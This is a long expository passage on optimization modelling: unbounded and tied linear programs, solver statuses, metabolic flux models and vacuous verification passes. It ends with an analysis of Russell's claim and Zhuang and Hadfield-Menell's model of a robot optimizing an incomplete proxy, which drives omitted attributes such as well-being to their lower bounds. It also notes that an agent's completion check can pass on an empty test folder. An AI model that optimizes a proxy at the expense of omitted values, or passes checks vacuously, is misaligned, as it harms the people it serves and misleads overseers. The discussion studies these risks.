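Omitting the trading cost had also distorted the bounded results. For one call option, the cheapest portfolio certain to cover its payout cost 37.50, while a trader holding the option could safely raise 52.96 against it. The second figure should never exceed the first. With the trading cost included, the figures were 45.80 and 43.43.

In currency markets, an unbounded direction in a model can reflect a real but brief opportunity. A trader who changes dollars into euros, then yen, then back into dollars sometimes ends up with more dollars. *Triangular arbitrage as an interaction among foreign exchange rates* found such opportunities for about ninety minutes a day in its data, and its simulated trader could profit by spotting and completing the trades within a few seconds. *The Mirage of Triangular Arbitrage in the Spot Foreign Exchange Market* (Fenn, Howison and colleagues, 2008) also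 found real opportunities, but most were small and short. To profit over a long period, a trader would have had to beat competitors to an unrealistically large share of them.

Even without competitors, the trader's own purchases move the price. Some cryptocurrency exchanges set prices by a formula, so this effect can be calculated exactly. *Solving the Convex Flow Problem* (2024) gives a version in which an exchange holds reserves R₁ and R₂ of two assets, and a trader who pays in m of the first receives mR₂/(R₁ + m) of the second, so each additional unit paid in buys less. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (2019) shows that arbitrage against such an exchange has a finite best trade.

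If a wood merchant used this rule with reserves of 5,000 in money and 1,000 units of wood, the first unit would cost about 5. Someone able to resell any amount at 6 should buy until the merchant's price reaches 6, spending about 477 on 87 units for a profit of about 46. A model with a fixed buying price of 5 would correctly show that buying wood to resell is profitable, but it would set no limit on how much to buy.

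*Discretized reality and spurious profits in stochastic programming models for asset/liability management* warns that representing the future with a sample of scenarios can introduce arbitrage that exists only in the model. If one asset happens to beat another in every sampled scenario, borrowing the second to buy the first appears to guarantee a profit. The solver's output is the same whether or not the opportunity is real, so someone has to check the direction it returns against the market.

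Dual problems are another exception to the textbook rule. In the comments on the blog post *my infinity is bigger than your*, Rubin (2011) points out that an unbounded dual can make sense because it indicates that the original problem has too many constraints. In an example from MOSEK's *Debugging infeasibility*, two stores need a total of 1,300 units of goods, but the only two plants that can supply them together produce 1,200. The dual is unbounded along a direction that involves only those stores and plants, and each step in that direction increases the dual objective by 100, the size of the shortage.

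### What solvers report

Proving that a problem is unbounded takes both a direction and a feasible point, and many solvers stop once they have the direction. JuMP therefore calls this status "dual infeasible" instead of "unbounded", as *Infeasibility certificates* explains. Gurobi uses "unbounded", but Tobias Achterberg explained in the forum thread *Obtain feasible solution for Unbounded problem* (2017) that it means only that a direction exists. If the workshop's owner adds the impossible order for 40 chairs to the formulation with the mistyped price, the buy-and-resell direction is still there, so a solver could report "unbounded" for a problem with no feasible plan.

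The combined status "infeasible or unbounded" usually comes from *presolve*, which simplifies a model before the main algorithm starts. ILOG's *The Effect of Preprocessing on Feasibility* (2003), from the manual for the solver CPLEX, describes two kinds of simplification. Those that ignore the objective can detect only infeasibility, and those that ignore the sizes of the limits can detect only unboundedness. Presolve assumes that the model has a finite optimum. A contradiction proves this assumption false but doesn't necessarily show whether the model is infeasible or unbounded. According to the manual, presolve stops there because doing so saves considerable time. CPLEX still has the combined status, according to IBM's *CPX_STAT_INForUNBD*.

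When a solver reports that a problem is "infeasible or unbounded", the analyst can find out which by deleting the objective and solving again. If the solver now finds a feasible plan, the original problem was unbounded. AIMMS's *Debug Infeasible or Unbounded Results* suggests keeping the objective but limiting its value, which works similarly. Gurobi users can also switch off the simplifications that cause the ambiguity and run the model again.

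The analyst can next examine the direction in which the objective improves without limit. Gurobi's *UnbdRay* describes a setting that makes the solver return this direction, though only for linear models without whole-number variables. MOSEK can print a report listing the variables and constraints involved, but it warns that blocking the reported direction may leave the problem unsolvable for another reason. Where no direction is available, the analyst can fix the objective at an extreme value and see how the solver reaches it.

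An older method is to put very large limits on all the profitable variables, solve again, and look for enormous values in the solution. *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs* (McCarl, 1998) demonstrates this on a model of two farms. McCarl entered the price of cattle on one farm in cents instead of dollars and removed the limits on rented land. With limits of a million, the solution showed a profit of about $70 billion from a million cattle and some 900,000 acres of rented land. The enormous values were all for cattle, crops and land on the same farm, which showed where the two errors were.

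Neither error alone would have made this model unbounded. At McCarl's prices, raising an animal on rented land costs about $199 and brings in $185, so with the correct cattle price, renting land for cattle would have lost money. With the price in cents but the land limits in place, the farm would have had room for at most 600 cattle, and the solver would have reported an optimum.

### The trouble with artificial bounds

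Limits like McCarl's help find a fault, but they also change the solver's status from "unbounded" to "optimal". If the workshop's owner responds to the warning by capping wood sales but never corrects the buying price, the solver recommends 50 tables and no chairs in every case below. The last column shows what the owner would really earn when buying wood at 7.

| Cap on wood sold | Wood bought | Reported profit | Actual profit |
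|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,080 | 1,001,100 | −999,060 |
| 100 | 180 | 1,200 | 840 |
| 0 | 80 | 1,100 | 940 |

Each extra unit under the cap adds 1 to the reported profit and subtracts 1 from the actual profit. A cap of a million gives an absurd answer, like Dantzig's 500 gallons of vinegar, which a person would notice but a program that checks only the status would not. With a cap of 100, the loss is much smaller, but the plan looks sensible and the owner may never find the mistake. Even with resale banned, the owner earns 60 less than under the best plan, because the wrong price still makes tables look too profitable. An artificial bound can therefore make a mistake harder to diagnose. McCarl calls unbounded and infeasible models "typically the easy cases", and says that optimal but unrealistic answers are harder.

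Very large bounds can also fail for numerical reasons. Rubin had CPLEX maximize x subject to x ≤ M. With M at 10¹⁰, the solver found the optimum with presolve off but reported the problem as unbounded with presolve on. Presolve treated any bound that large as infinite, because substituting such numbers into other constraints can cause serious rounding errors.

There is still a good case for bounding every variable, provided the bounds come from the real problem. In *Top Ten Secrets to Success with Optimization*, Brown (2004) tells military analysts that no real decision is unbounded and that they should work out each bound themselves. For example, he asks how many tanks could be made from the world's annual steel production. If the model's data imply 2.1 tanks, or 10 billion, the data or the description of tank production must be wrong. A solver can derive bounds automatically, but only from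 the same data, so it can't detect errors in them.

The workshop's owner could ask how much wood the merchant can deliver in a month. That limit belongs in the formulation anyway, and it would contain the damage from a mistyped price. If nobody knows a realistic limit, the analyst can invent a large one and check whether it binds. In a linear program, a limit that doesn't bind has no effect on the optimal value, as with the 40-chair limit on sales. If the invented limit does bind, the analyst should treat the model as unbounded and look for the cause.

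McCarl left large bounds permanently in the farmers' labour model. Farmers who entered inconsistent wages got a plan to buy and sell a huge amount of labour, so they could often find and correct the mistake themselves.

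## Ties, trivial answers and other choices the model leaves open

Unlike an unbounded problem, which has no best answer, a formulation can have many equally good ones, and the solver returns just one of them. Users who get a strange answer this way often call it "degenerate", which has three meanings in optimization.

### Three meanings of "degenerate"

A *degenerate vertex* is a corner where more constraints meet than are needed to fix the point. Suppose the workshop also has storage space for at most 40 pieces of furniture. Two constraints are enough to fix a point on a two-dimensional graph, but at 20 tables and 20 chairs the wood, labour and space limits all bind. The best plan still earns 1,000, but the shadow prices become ambiguous. Losing an hour of labour still reduces earnings by 2.5, while an extra hour now adds nothing because there is no room for more furniture. A solver may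 report either number. The simplex method can also waste steps at such a corner and, in rare cases, repeat them forever, although standard rules for choosing the next step prevent this.

*Alternative optima*, or ties, are different answers that share the best objective value. If two suppliers sell identical screws at the same price, every way of splitting the order between them is optimal.

A *trivial answer* meets every written condition but is useless. Suppose a hospital's formulation limits nurses' hours, requires rest between shifts and minimizes the wage bill, but is missing the constraint that wards must have nurses. The empty schedule is then the only optimum, and it lies at an ordinary corner, so the other two meanings don't apply.

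### The workshop with a tie

Suppose the profit on a table rises from 30 to 40, and wood and labour are again the only limits. Tables and chairs now both earn 10 per unit of wood, so every plan that uses all the wood and at most 100 hours of labour earns 1,200, the most the workshop can make. These plans lie along one edge of the feasible set, from 30 tables and no chairs to 20 tables and 20 chairs.

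The simplex method stops at one end of this edge or the other. A common rule is to begin with the product that has the highest profit per piece. From an empty plan, this rule takes the method to 30 tables, where it stops because neither neighbouring corner is more profitable. If the method begins with chairs, it moves to 33⅓ chairs, then to 20 tables and 20 chairs, and stops there.

*Interior-point methods* move through the inside of the feasible set instead of along its edges. According to Güler and colleagues, in *Degeneracy in interior point methods*, many of them converge to the *analytic centre* of the tied answers, the point where the product of the remaining slacks is largest. Gurobi's staff gave a user the same explanation in *Determine the solution from the optimal facet in LP*. A plan on the tied edge with c chairs has 30 − c/2 tables and 40 − 2c spare hours, so the method in effect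 maximizes c(30 − c/2)(40 − 2c).

| Method | Tables | Chairs | Labour used | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, starting with tables | 30 | 0 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Simplex, starting with chairs | 20 | 20 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Interior-point, no final step to a corner | 25.5 | 9.0 | 78 | 1,200 |

Many solvers run a *crossover* step after an interior-point method to move the answer to a corner. In *Does function linprog by interior point method have crossover process*, a MATLAB user described getting "totally different solutions" from two methods on the same problem and traced the difference to a tie.

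An owner who sees only the first row of the table might conclude that chairs aren't worth making. To check this, the owner can require a profit of at least 1,200, then minimize and maximize the number of chairs. The answers are 0 and 20, so the model gives no reason to prefer one number in that range over another.

Near-ties can mislead in the same way. If a table earns 40.10, the only optimum is 30 tables for a profit of 1,203, but 20 tables and 20 chairs still earn 1,202. Few workshops know their profits that accurately, so it makes sense to allow a slightly lower profit when computing the range. Modellers sometimes also generate a set of near-optimal alternatives.

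### Indifference and exploitation

Suppose the owner wants some chairs for the shop window but left this out of the model. The plan with no chairs is a bad answer, but it scores the same as the plan with 20. Adding 0.01 to the profit per chair makes 20 tables and 20 chairs the only optimum. A labour cost of 0.01 per hour also breaks the tie, but in favour of 30 tables and no chairs, so the owner has to pick a tie-breaker that reflects the real preference.

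A tiny cost doesn't rule out the 60-chair plan that the solver returned when the labour limit was missing, because at the original profits that plan scored 200 more than the best workable one. If the owner charges for labour instead of restoring the limit, the solver still returns 60 chairs until the charge reaches 2.5 per hour, the shadow price of labour. Above 2.5 it switches to 30 tables and no chairs, which isn't the best plan either.

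It is reasonable to call the 60 chairs *exploitation*, because the omission made a forbidden plan score higher than any allowed one. In a tie, which is a case of *indifference*, the bad answer scores the same as a good one, and the search may return it only because of where it started. Simultaneous charging and discharging in the battery models was exploitation when prices were negative and indifference when the price was zero.

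A solver that returns an empty nursing schedule is exploiting the model, because leaving every shift unstaffed saves the entire wage bill. If staffing a shift costs 300, a penalty of 1 for each empty shift will still leave the schedule empty. The penalty would have to exceed 300 for the solver to fill the shifts. It is simpler to add a constraint that every shift must have a nurse.

A second objective is often a safer way to break ties than a small cost. The owner first maximizes profit, then requires a profit of 1,200 and maximizes the number of chairs. This takes two runs but can't reduce profit. In a linear program, a small enough cost doesn't reduce profit either, and it takes only one run. But, as with the storage fees, a cost that is too small for the solver's accuracy settings may have no effect.

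### Metabolic models with many best answers

Biologists have measured how much a tie can leave open. A bacterium lives by means of hundreds of chemical reactions, and most of their rates are hard to measure. *Flux balance analysis* estimates them with a linear program:

- maximize g·v (growth)
- subject to Sv = 0
- l ≤ v ≤ u

Here v lists the rates of the reactions, called *fluxes*, and g picks out the flux that represents growth. Each row of S describes one substance, with positive entries for reactions that make it and negative entries for reactions that use it. So Sv = 0 means that the cell uses up every substance as fast as it makes it or takes it in. The limits l and u include, for example, how fast the cell can absorb sugar.

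Cells often have several routes from one substance to another, so many flux patterns can give the same growth. Mahadevan and Schilling (2003), in *The effects of alternate optimal solutions in constraint-based genome-scale metabolic models*, studied the resulting range of values for each flux in a model of the bacterium *E. coli*. The method, now called *flux variability analysis*, fixes growth at its maximum, or slightly below, and then minimizes and maximizes each flux in turn. The workshop's owner used the same check for chairs.

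*Escher-FBA*, an article about a web tool for these models, gives an example for *E. coli* near its maximum growth rate. One reaction in the main pathway for breaking down sugar has a range of 15.44 to 16.68 units, so the model nearly determines it. Another, in a side route, can be anywhere from 0 to 2.64. A single run would give one number for each reaction and would not show that the second number is mostly arbitrary.

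Reed and Palsson (2004), in *Genome-Scale In Silico Models of E. coli Have Multiple Equivalent Phenotypic States*, listed individual tied optima. They simulated *E. coli* under 136 growth conditions, using 88 food sources with oxygen and 48 of those without it. They required each new solution to shut off at least one reaction that the previous one had used. Many foods had too many optima to list, so they stopped at 500 per condition and collected 56,756 in total. The list included only corner solutions, and any mixture of tied corners for the same condition is also optimal.

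The ties affected a fairly small part of the network. Under a typical condition, the optimal pattern used 294 of the 931 internal reactions, and 49 fluxes could vary. Across all 136 conditions, 140 internal reactions varied at least once. What the cell absorbed and released varied in only 2 conditions. A reader can therefore usually trust a single optimum for how fast the bacterium grows or what it excretes, but not for which enzymes it uses.

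An arbitrary choice can also affect later calculations. One method predicts a mutant bacterium's behavior by finding the flux pattern closest to the normal bacterium's. Mahadevan and Schilling point out that the normal pattern usually comes from a linear program with ties, so choosing a different optimum may change the prediction for the mutant.

The assumption that cells maximize growth is also doubtful. *Estimating Metabolic Fluxes Using a Maximum Network Flexibility Paradigm* found that maximizing growth narrows the range of possible fluxes to between 10% and 30% of what it would otherwise be. But in the *E. coli* and yeast models it studied, measured growth was only 60% to 80% of the computed maximum, and many more flux patterns are possible at those rates.

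### Loops that go nowhere

Some tied patterns are physically impossible. Suppose a cell absorbs up to 10 units of substance A, and reaction 1 turns A into B, which the cell needs for growth. Reaction 2 can turn B into C, and reaction 3 can turn C back into A. If nobody knows the maximum rates, modellers often enter a large number such as 1,000. Growth can't exceed 10, and the most direct pattern has reaction 1 running at 10 and the other two at zero. But adding 500 to all three reactions leaves growth at 10 and still satisfies Sv = 0, because the loop uses up all the extra A, B and C it makes.

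A real loop like this can't run, because each reaction needs a drop in energy and energy can't drop at every step around a closed loop. In the terms used earlier for unbounded problems, the loop is a direction d with p·d = 0, along which the plan can change without limit and without improving. *Interplay between Constraints, Objectives, and Optimality for Genome-Scale Stoichiometric Models* describes the set of optimal patterns using corners and directions, and the directions include such cycles.

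Loops usually appear in a solution because the objective value is the same with or without them. The *Loopless FBA* documentation for COBRApy, a widely used modelling package, says loops are mostly not a major issue because users can usually convert the solution to an equivalent one without them.

Flux variability analysis changes that, because it maximizes the looping reactions themselves. In the example, it gives reaction 1 a range of 10 to 1,000, where 1,000 is only a placeholder someone entered. The only physically possible value at full growth is 10.

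When the objective is growth, minimizing total flux as a second step removes the loop. Subtracting 500 from the flux through each of the three reactions leaves growth unchanged and lowers the total by 1,500. *Manually curated genome-scale reconstruction of the metabolic network of Bacillus megaterium DSM319* used this kind of tie-breaker to choose the most plausible flux pattern, and *Variational kinetics* (2026) puts total flux directly into the objective of a single linear program. The second step doesn't help when the objective is the flux through reaction 1, because the loop increases that flux and the second step can't reduce it.

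Schellenberger, Lewis and Palsson (2011), in *Elimination of thermodynamically infeasible loops in steady-state metabolic models*, wrote the missing physics as a constraint. Each internal reaction gets a driving force, which must point in the direction of its flux, and the forces around every loop must add up to zero. The constraint needs no measurements of energies or concentrations, and it brought the models' results closer to experimental data. But it needs yes-or-no variables for reaction directions, which make large models much slower to solve. As recently as 2025, *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Loopless Flux Distributions in Metabolic Networks* explored ways to make it practical for models of whole organisms.

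Noor, Lewis and Milo (2012), in *A proof for loop-law constraints in stoichiometric metabolic networks*, proved that this constraint removes every flux pattern that contains a loop and no others, so it doesn't exclude patterns that real cells use. They give each substance an energy level and require every active reaction to go from a higher level to a lower one. By Gordan's theorem, a result in linear algebra, such levels exist exactly when the flux pattern has no loop. In the example, a running loop would need A to be higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, which is impossible. Reed and Palsson had instead set 17 reactions to zero, which also rules out any legitimate use of those reactions.

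Noor and colleagues add that a cell in which no reaction runs also passes the test. A modeller who doesn't want this trivial answer has to exclude it explicitly.

Metabolic models also contain impossible cycles that the optimizer does exploit. Cells store energy by charging a molecule called ATP, and some models can charge it without any food. *Erroneous energy-generating cycles in published genome scale metabolic networks* (Fritzemeier, Hartleb and colleagues, 2017) found such cycles in over 85% of models that nobody had extensively checked by hand. The extra energy can raise predicted growth, so a tie-breaker won't remove these cycles. *Unveiling Metabolic Engineering Strategies by Quantitative Heterologous Pathway Design* started from an uncorrected model that combined reactions from 35 species. That model produced 100 molecules of acetate per molecule of glucose, though the glucose contains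 only enough carbon for 3.

### Properties that hold because nothing happens

Trivial answers are also a problem in *formal verification*, which uses mathematics to prove that a chip or program meets its specification. A tool called a *model checker* examines every possible behaviour of a model of the system. A typical property to check is that every request eventually receives a grant. As Kupferman and Vardi explain in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, this property holds in a system where nobody ever sends a request. The statement "if there is a request, a grant follows" is true whenever there is no request. Verification engineers call this *vacuous* satisfaction.

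The same is true of the tied workshop. If the owner requires every chair to be inspected, the plan with no chairs meets the requirement without any inspections.

A vacuous pass can hide a serious fault. If an engineer models the chip's surroundings incorrectly, so that the request signal never switches on, the tool will report that the property holds even if the part of the chip that issues grants is completely broken. Researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the surroundings.

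An engineer can detect a vacuous pass by replacing part of the property with something impossible and running the tool again. If "every request is followed by a grant" holds, and "every request is followed by an impossible event" holds too, there were no requests. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies a similar test to recorded signals by checking whether the signal satisfies "a request never happens." Some tools also show the engineer an example in which a request occurs and is followed by a grant.

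These checks are now standard in commercial model checkers, but they add running time. According to *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, the basic case takes at most about one extra run of the tool for each part of the property, but the work can become much harder if the same part appears several times. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, adds that engineers don't consider every vacuous pass a problem, so a user may wait a long time for a warning that doesn't matter. This is less alarming than the IBM report, but the two are compatible if early runs on a new design catch the worst mistakes.

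Such checks are rarer outside formal verification. The software that runs an AI agent often uses a handwritten check, such as a command or a set of tests, to decide whether the agent has finished a task. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), these handwritten checks have no equivalent of automatic vacuity detection. For example, a rule that every test in a folder must pass would also accept an empty folder, unless another rule required the folder to contain tests.

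## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The empty nursing schedule and the empty test folder were useless, and one more constraint would have ruled them out. Sometimes the constraints are all correct but the objective leaves out something people care about. People can carry out the solver's plan, but it may be worse than another plan they could have chosen, or than the situation they started with.

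Suppose the workshop's owner also wants to teach an apprentice during the same 100 hours of labour. If a is the number of hours spent teaching, the labour constraint becomes 2t + 3c + a ≤ 100. The objective is still the profit, 30t + 20c. Each hour of teaching would lower the profit by 2.5, the shadow price of labour, so the solver sets a to zero and returns the usual 20 tables and 20 chairs. If an hour of teaching is worth 4 to the owner, the best plan is 30 tables, no chairs and 40 hours of teaching, which is worth 900 + 160 = 1,060, compared with 1,000 for the solver's plan.

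### Russell's claim and its premises

People who work on AI safety often repeat a general version of this from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the solution may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. Like Wiener, he compared this to old stories about wishes, such as that of King Midas.

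Russell was replying to Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that the mythology around AI does harm, rather than the algorithms. Russell's claim was one step in a longer argument, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* summarizes. His main concern was that an advanced AI would make very good decisions in pursuit of a goal that didn't quite match human values.

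The word "often" matters because the claim depends on three premises. One is that the omitted thing competes with the objective for a scarce resource. If a neighbour taught the apprentice for free, teaching would take none of the workshop's hours, and any amount of it would give the same profit. The solver might still return zero teaching, but only because the simplex method usually starts there.

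The optimizer must also be able to change the omitted thing. If the owner had already promised the apprentice ten hours and entered 90 hours of labour instead of 100, teaching wouldn't be a decision variable and the solver couldn't cut it. Finally, the omitted thing must have no other protection, such as a constraint. With the constraint a ≥ 10, the solver returns exactly ten hours of teaching and a profit of 975. The constraint protects those ten hours, but not the other 30 that the owner would have wanted. Russell's phrase "unconstrained" variables covers this last premise but not the other two.

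The solver can also push an omitted quantity to a high extreme. If the workshop's fastest saw is also its noisiest and the objective leaves out noise, the solver will run that saw for as long as doing so adds to profit. This is the same problem as the missing hours of teaching if we treat quiet as the omitted good.

### A model with a limited resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built the three premises into a mathematical model. A human wants to improve the world but has to work through a robot, and can't give the robot a complete list of what matters. The model has these parts:

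- A state s gives the levels of L attributes of the world.
- The human's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better if nothing else changes.
- A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The cost function C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything uses up more of what is available.
- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.
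- The robot's proxy objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. It is continuous and strictly increasing in those J.

The robot starts from a given state and moves the world gradually through feasible states. Its proxy score eventually approaches the highest feasible value, or grows without limit if there is none. The model includes no other assumptions about the route.

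Their Theorem 1 is that if the state settles at some point s*, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there. The proof takes five steps:

1. Suppose that at s* some unmentioned attribute k is above its lower bound.
2. Lower k slightly, keeping it above the bound. Because C is strictly increasing, the new state costs strictly less, which frees some of the resource.
3. Raise an attribute j that the proxy does mention. Because C is continuous, a small enough increase uses no more than the freed resource, so the state is still feasible.
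4. The proxy score is now higher, because it depends on j and not on k.
5. So s* didn't have the highest feasible proxy score, and the robot would not have settled there.

Step 2 requires that the robot can change k and that only the lower bound limits how far k falls. Steps 2 and 3 together require that j and k draw on the same resource. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the paper formalizes several ideas from the AI safety literature, including Russell's claim.

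Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its lower bound isn't necessarily a bad result. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example with two attributes, x and y. The feasible states satisfy x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. If neither attribute can be negative, maximizing the proxy gives x = 0 and y = 5, which also maximizes the true utility. Even with a complete objective, the optimum of a linear program often has many variables at zero.

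### Four attributes of a recommendation system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the harmful case with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

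With a lower bound of zero for each attribute, the best feasible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality puts those two at about 7.07 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.14.

Suppose the site starts with ad revenue and engagement quality at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The squares add up to 80, so there is some spare capacity. The table shows one possible route, in which the robot first uses the spare capacity and then cuts diversity and well-being equally.

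| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy first brings the site to the true optimum, but the robot continues past it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. When the proxy score reaches 14, the site's true utility is back where it started. Gaining the last 0.14 of the proxy score then lowers true utility by 1.86. Cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees only 1 of the 100 units of capacity, but the robot still does it because the proxy leaves diversity out.

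Whether the site ends up worse off depends on where it starts and how much the proxy leaves out. If all four attributes had started at 2, for a total of 8, the same proxy would have left the site much better off. A proxy that adds up J of the four attributes leads to a total of 10√J, so adding diversity as a third attribute would raise the total from its initial 16 to 17.32, even though well-being would still fall from 6 to zero.

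The lower bounds on diversity and well-being also limit the loss. If neither could fall below 1, the robot would stop at the second-to-last row of the table and the site would break even. With a lower bound of 3 for both, the final total would be 18.81, a clear gain.

### How large the loss can be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. With the lower bounds ignored, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be *compact* for every utility level u. Compact here means closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that either violates C(s) ≤ 0 or has utility below u.

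The theorem is that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the following result. For every utility level u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute k that the proxy leaves out, the robot ends at a utility of u or less if k's lower bound is low enough. Since u can be any number, the human can end up arbitrarily badly off.

The argument from the condition to this result starts with the states that are worth at least u and respect the lower bounds. These form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy score, P. If k is above its lower bound in that state, lowering k and raising a mentioned attribute, as in the proof of Theorem 1, gives a feasible state that scores more than P. The robot's score will therefore also pass P eventually, and from then on its state must be worth less than u. The workshop's bar for profit worked in the same way.

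A sufficient condition is easier to interpret. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the cost of that increase. The set is compact for every u if:

- utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute
- each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and tends to zero
- the cost of another unit of any attribute never falls below some positive minimum

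The condition on sensitivity means that each attribute has diminishing returns, so a trade that is worthwhile at first eventually stops being worthwhile.

Another of Neth's examples shows how the lower bound affects the loss. There are two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, and the true utility is x + y. A state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is happiness alone, the result depends on how far beauty can fall:

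| Lower bound on beauty | Final happiness | Final beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −5 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

Reducing beauty from 0 to −10 raises happiness by only 0.07, and the robot makes that trade whenever the bound allows it.

The website example doesn't behave like this, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. A negative number has a positive square, so pushing diversity below zero would use up capacity instead of freeing it. The model requires the cost function to be strictly increasing, and below zero it isn't. Optimizing the proxy gives a total of 14.14 however low the bounds are. The example shows that optimizing a proxy can go too far, but not that the loss is unlimited.

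Neth objects to the compactness condition because Theorem 2 describes what would happen if the lower bounds were low enough, and in reality they might not be. With a lower bound of zero in the happiness example, a world that starts with both attributes at 3 falls from 6 to 4.25, but one that starts with both at 2 improves from 4 to 4.25, even though the condition holds in both cases.

The condition also fails whenever utility has a lower limit. If no state is worth less than −100, the set for u = −100 includes every state that satisfies the cost limit. That set is unbounded, because attributes can fall forever once we ignore their lower bounds. But we could squeeze the utilities in the happiness example into the range from 0 to 1 without changing how the states rank. The robot would do the same thing, and the human would rank the outcome just as low. This seems to me the more serious objection,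 because a condition that depends on the scale of the utilities can't be what separates harmful omissions from harmless ones.

Neth instead proposes *Actual Balance*, which requires that some unmentioned attribute starts above its lower bound, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. By Theorem 1, a robot that settles under this condition will leave the world in a worse state than the starting one. A weaker condition, *Minimal Balance*, requires only that every best state keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its lower bound. It guarantees that the robot misses the best state, but the robot may still improve on the starting one.

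Actual Balance is stricter than necessary for the website, which fails the condition but still ends up worse off because the robot drives both well-being and diversity to zero. The condition fails because a site with no well-being could still reach a total of 17.32, above the starting total of 16, and the same is true of a site with no diversity. If ad revenue and engagement quality had each started at 3 instead of 2, the starting total would have been 18 and the condition would have held.

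In Neth's framework, the website ends 5.86 below its best possible state, so measuring diversity and well-being and adding them to the objective is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than 5.86 in the same units. But Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that an objective can include every attribute and still cause serious harm if it weights them wrongly.

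### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two ways to avoid the loss. One is to limit the robot's impact by requiring it to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. The human sets the proxy equal to the true utility with those attributes fixed at those levels. The two are then equal in every state the robot can reach, so raising the proxy score also raises the true utility. In the website example, the robot would stop in the second row of the table, with a total of 19.48.

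This removes the premise that the robot can change the omitted things. But the robot then has to leave alone many attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard. They cite research on limiting changes to the state of the world as a whole.

Their other approach is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in one it includes, before the human can react. The best guarantee against such a robot comes from switching it off immediately, which gains nothing.

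The result improves if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never changes attributes more than its gain in proxy score requires. The human can then build the proxy from the J attributes with the highest sensitivities. In this case, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that utility is smooth and concave and that cost is smooth and convex. They prove that, close enough to the current state, any efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility. The human has to update the proxy before the robot leaves that neighbourhood, so the robot mustn't change the world too quickly or interfere with the updates. The Alignment Newsletter notes that how often the human updates the proxy matters even though the model allows the robot to reverse any change.

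In the website example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the lowest attributes are the most sensitive. The designers were therefore right to choose ad revenue and engagement quality at the start. On the route in the table, that choice stays right until all four attributes reach 5, when the human should switch the robot off.

The guarantee could end earlier if the robot took another route, because it holds only until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. If the robot cut only diversity, this would happen with well-being still at 6 and the other three attributes at 4.62, for a total of 19.86, slightly below the best total.

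Combining the two approaches removes this shortfall. At each update, the human builds the proxy from the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot keeps all the others constant. Each round moves capacity from where it matters least to where it matters most, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to a best state. The website gets there in four rounds:

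| Attributes in the proxy | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Ad revenue, diversity | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
| Engagement quality, well-being | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| Ad revenue, engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

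No proxy in the table contains more than two attributes, but together they use all four. Neth objects that people rely on proxies because they can't measure some of the things they care about, and that choosing the right pair requires knowing how sensitive true utility is to each attribute. The method therefore helps designers who can measure everything but can't put it all into one objective, but not those who can't measure well-being.

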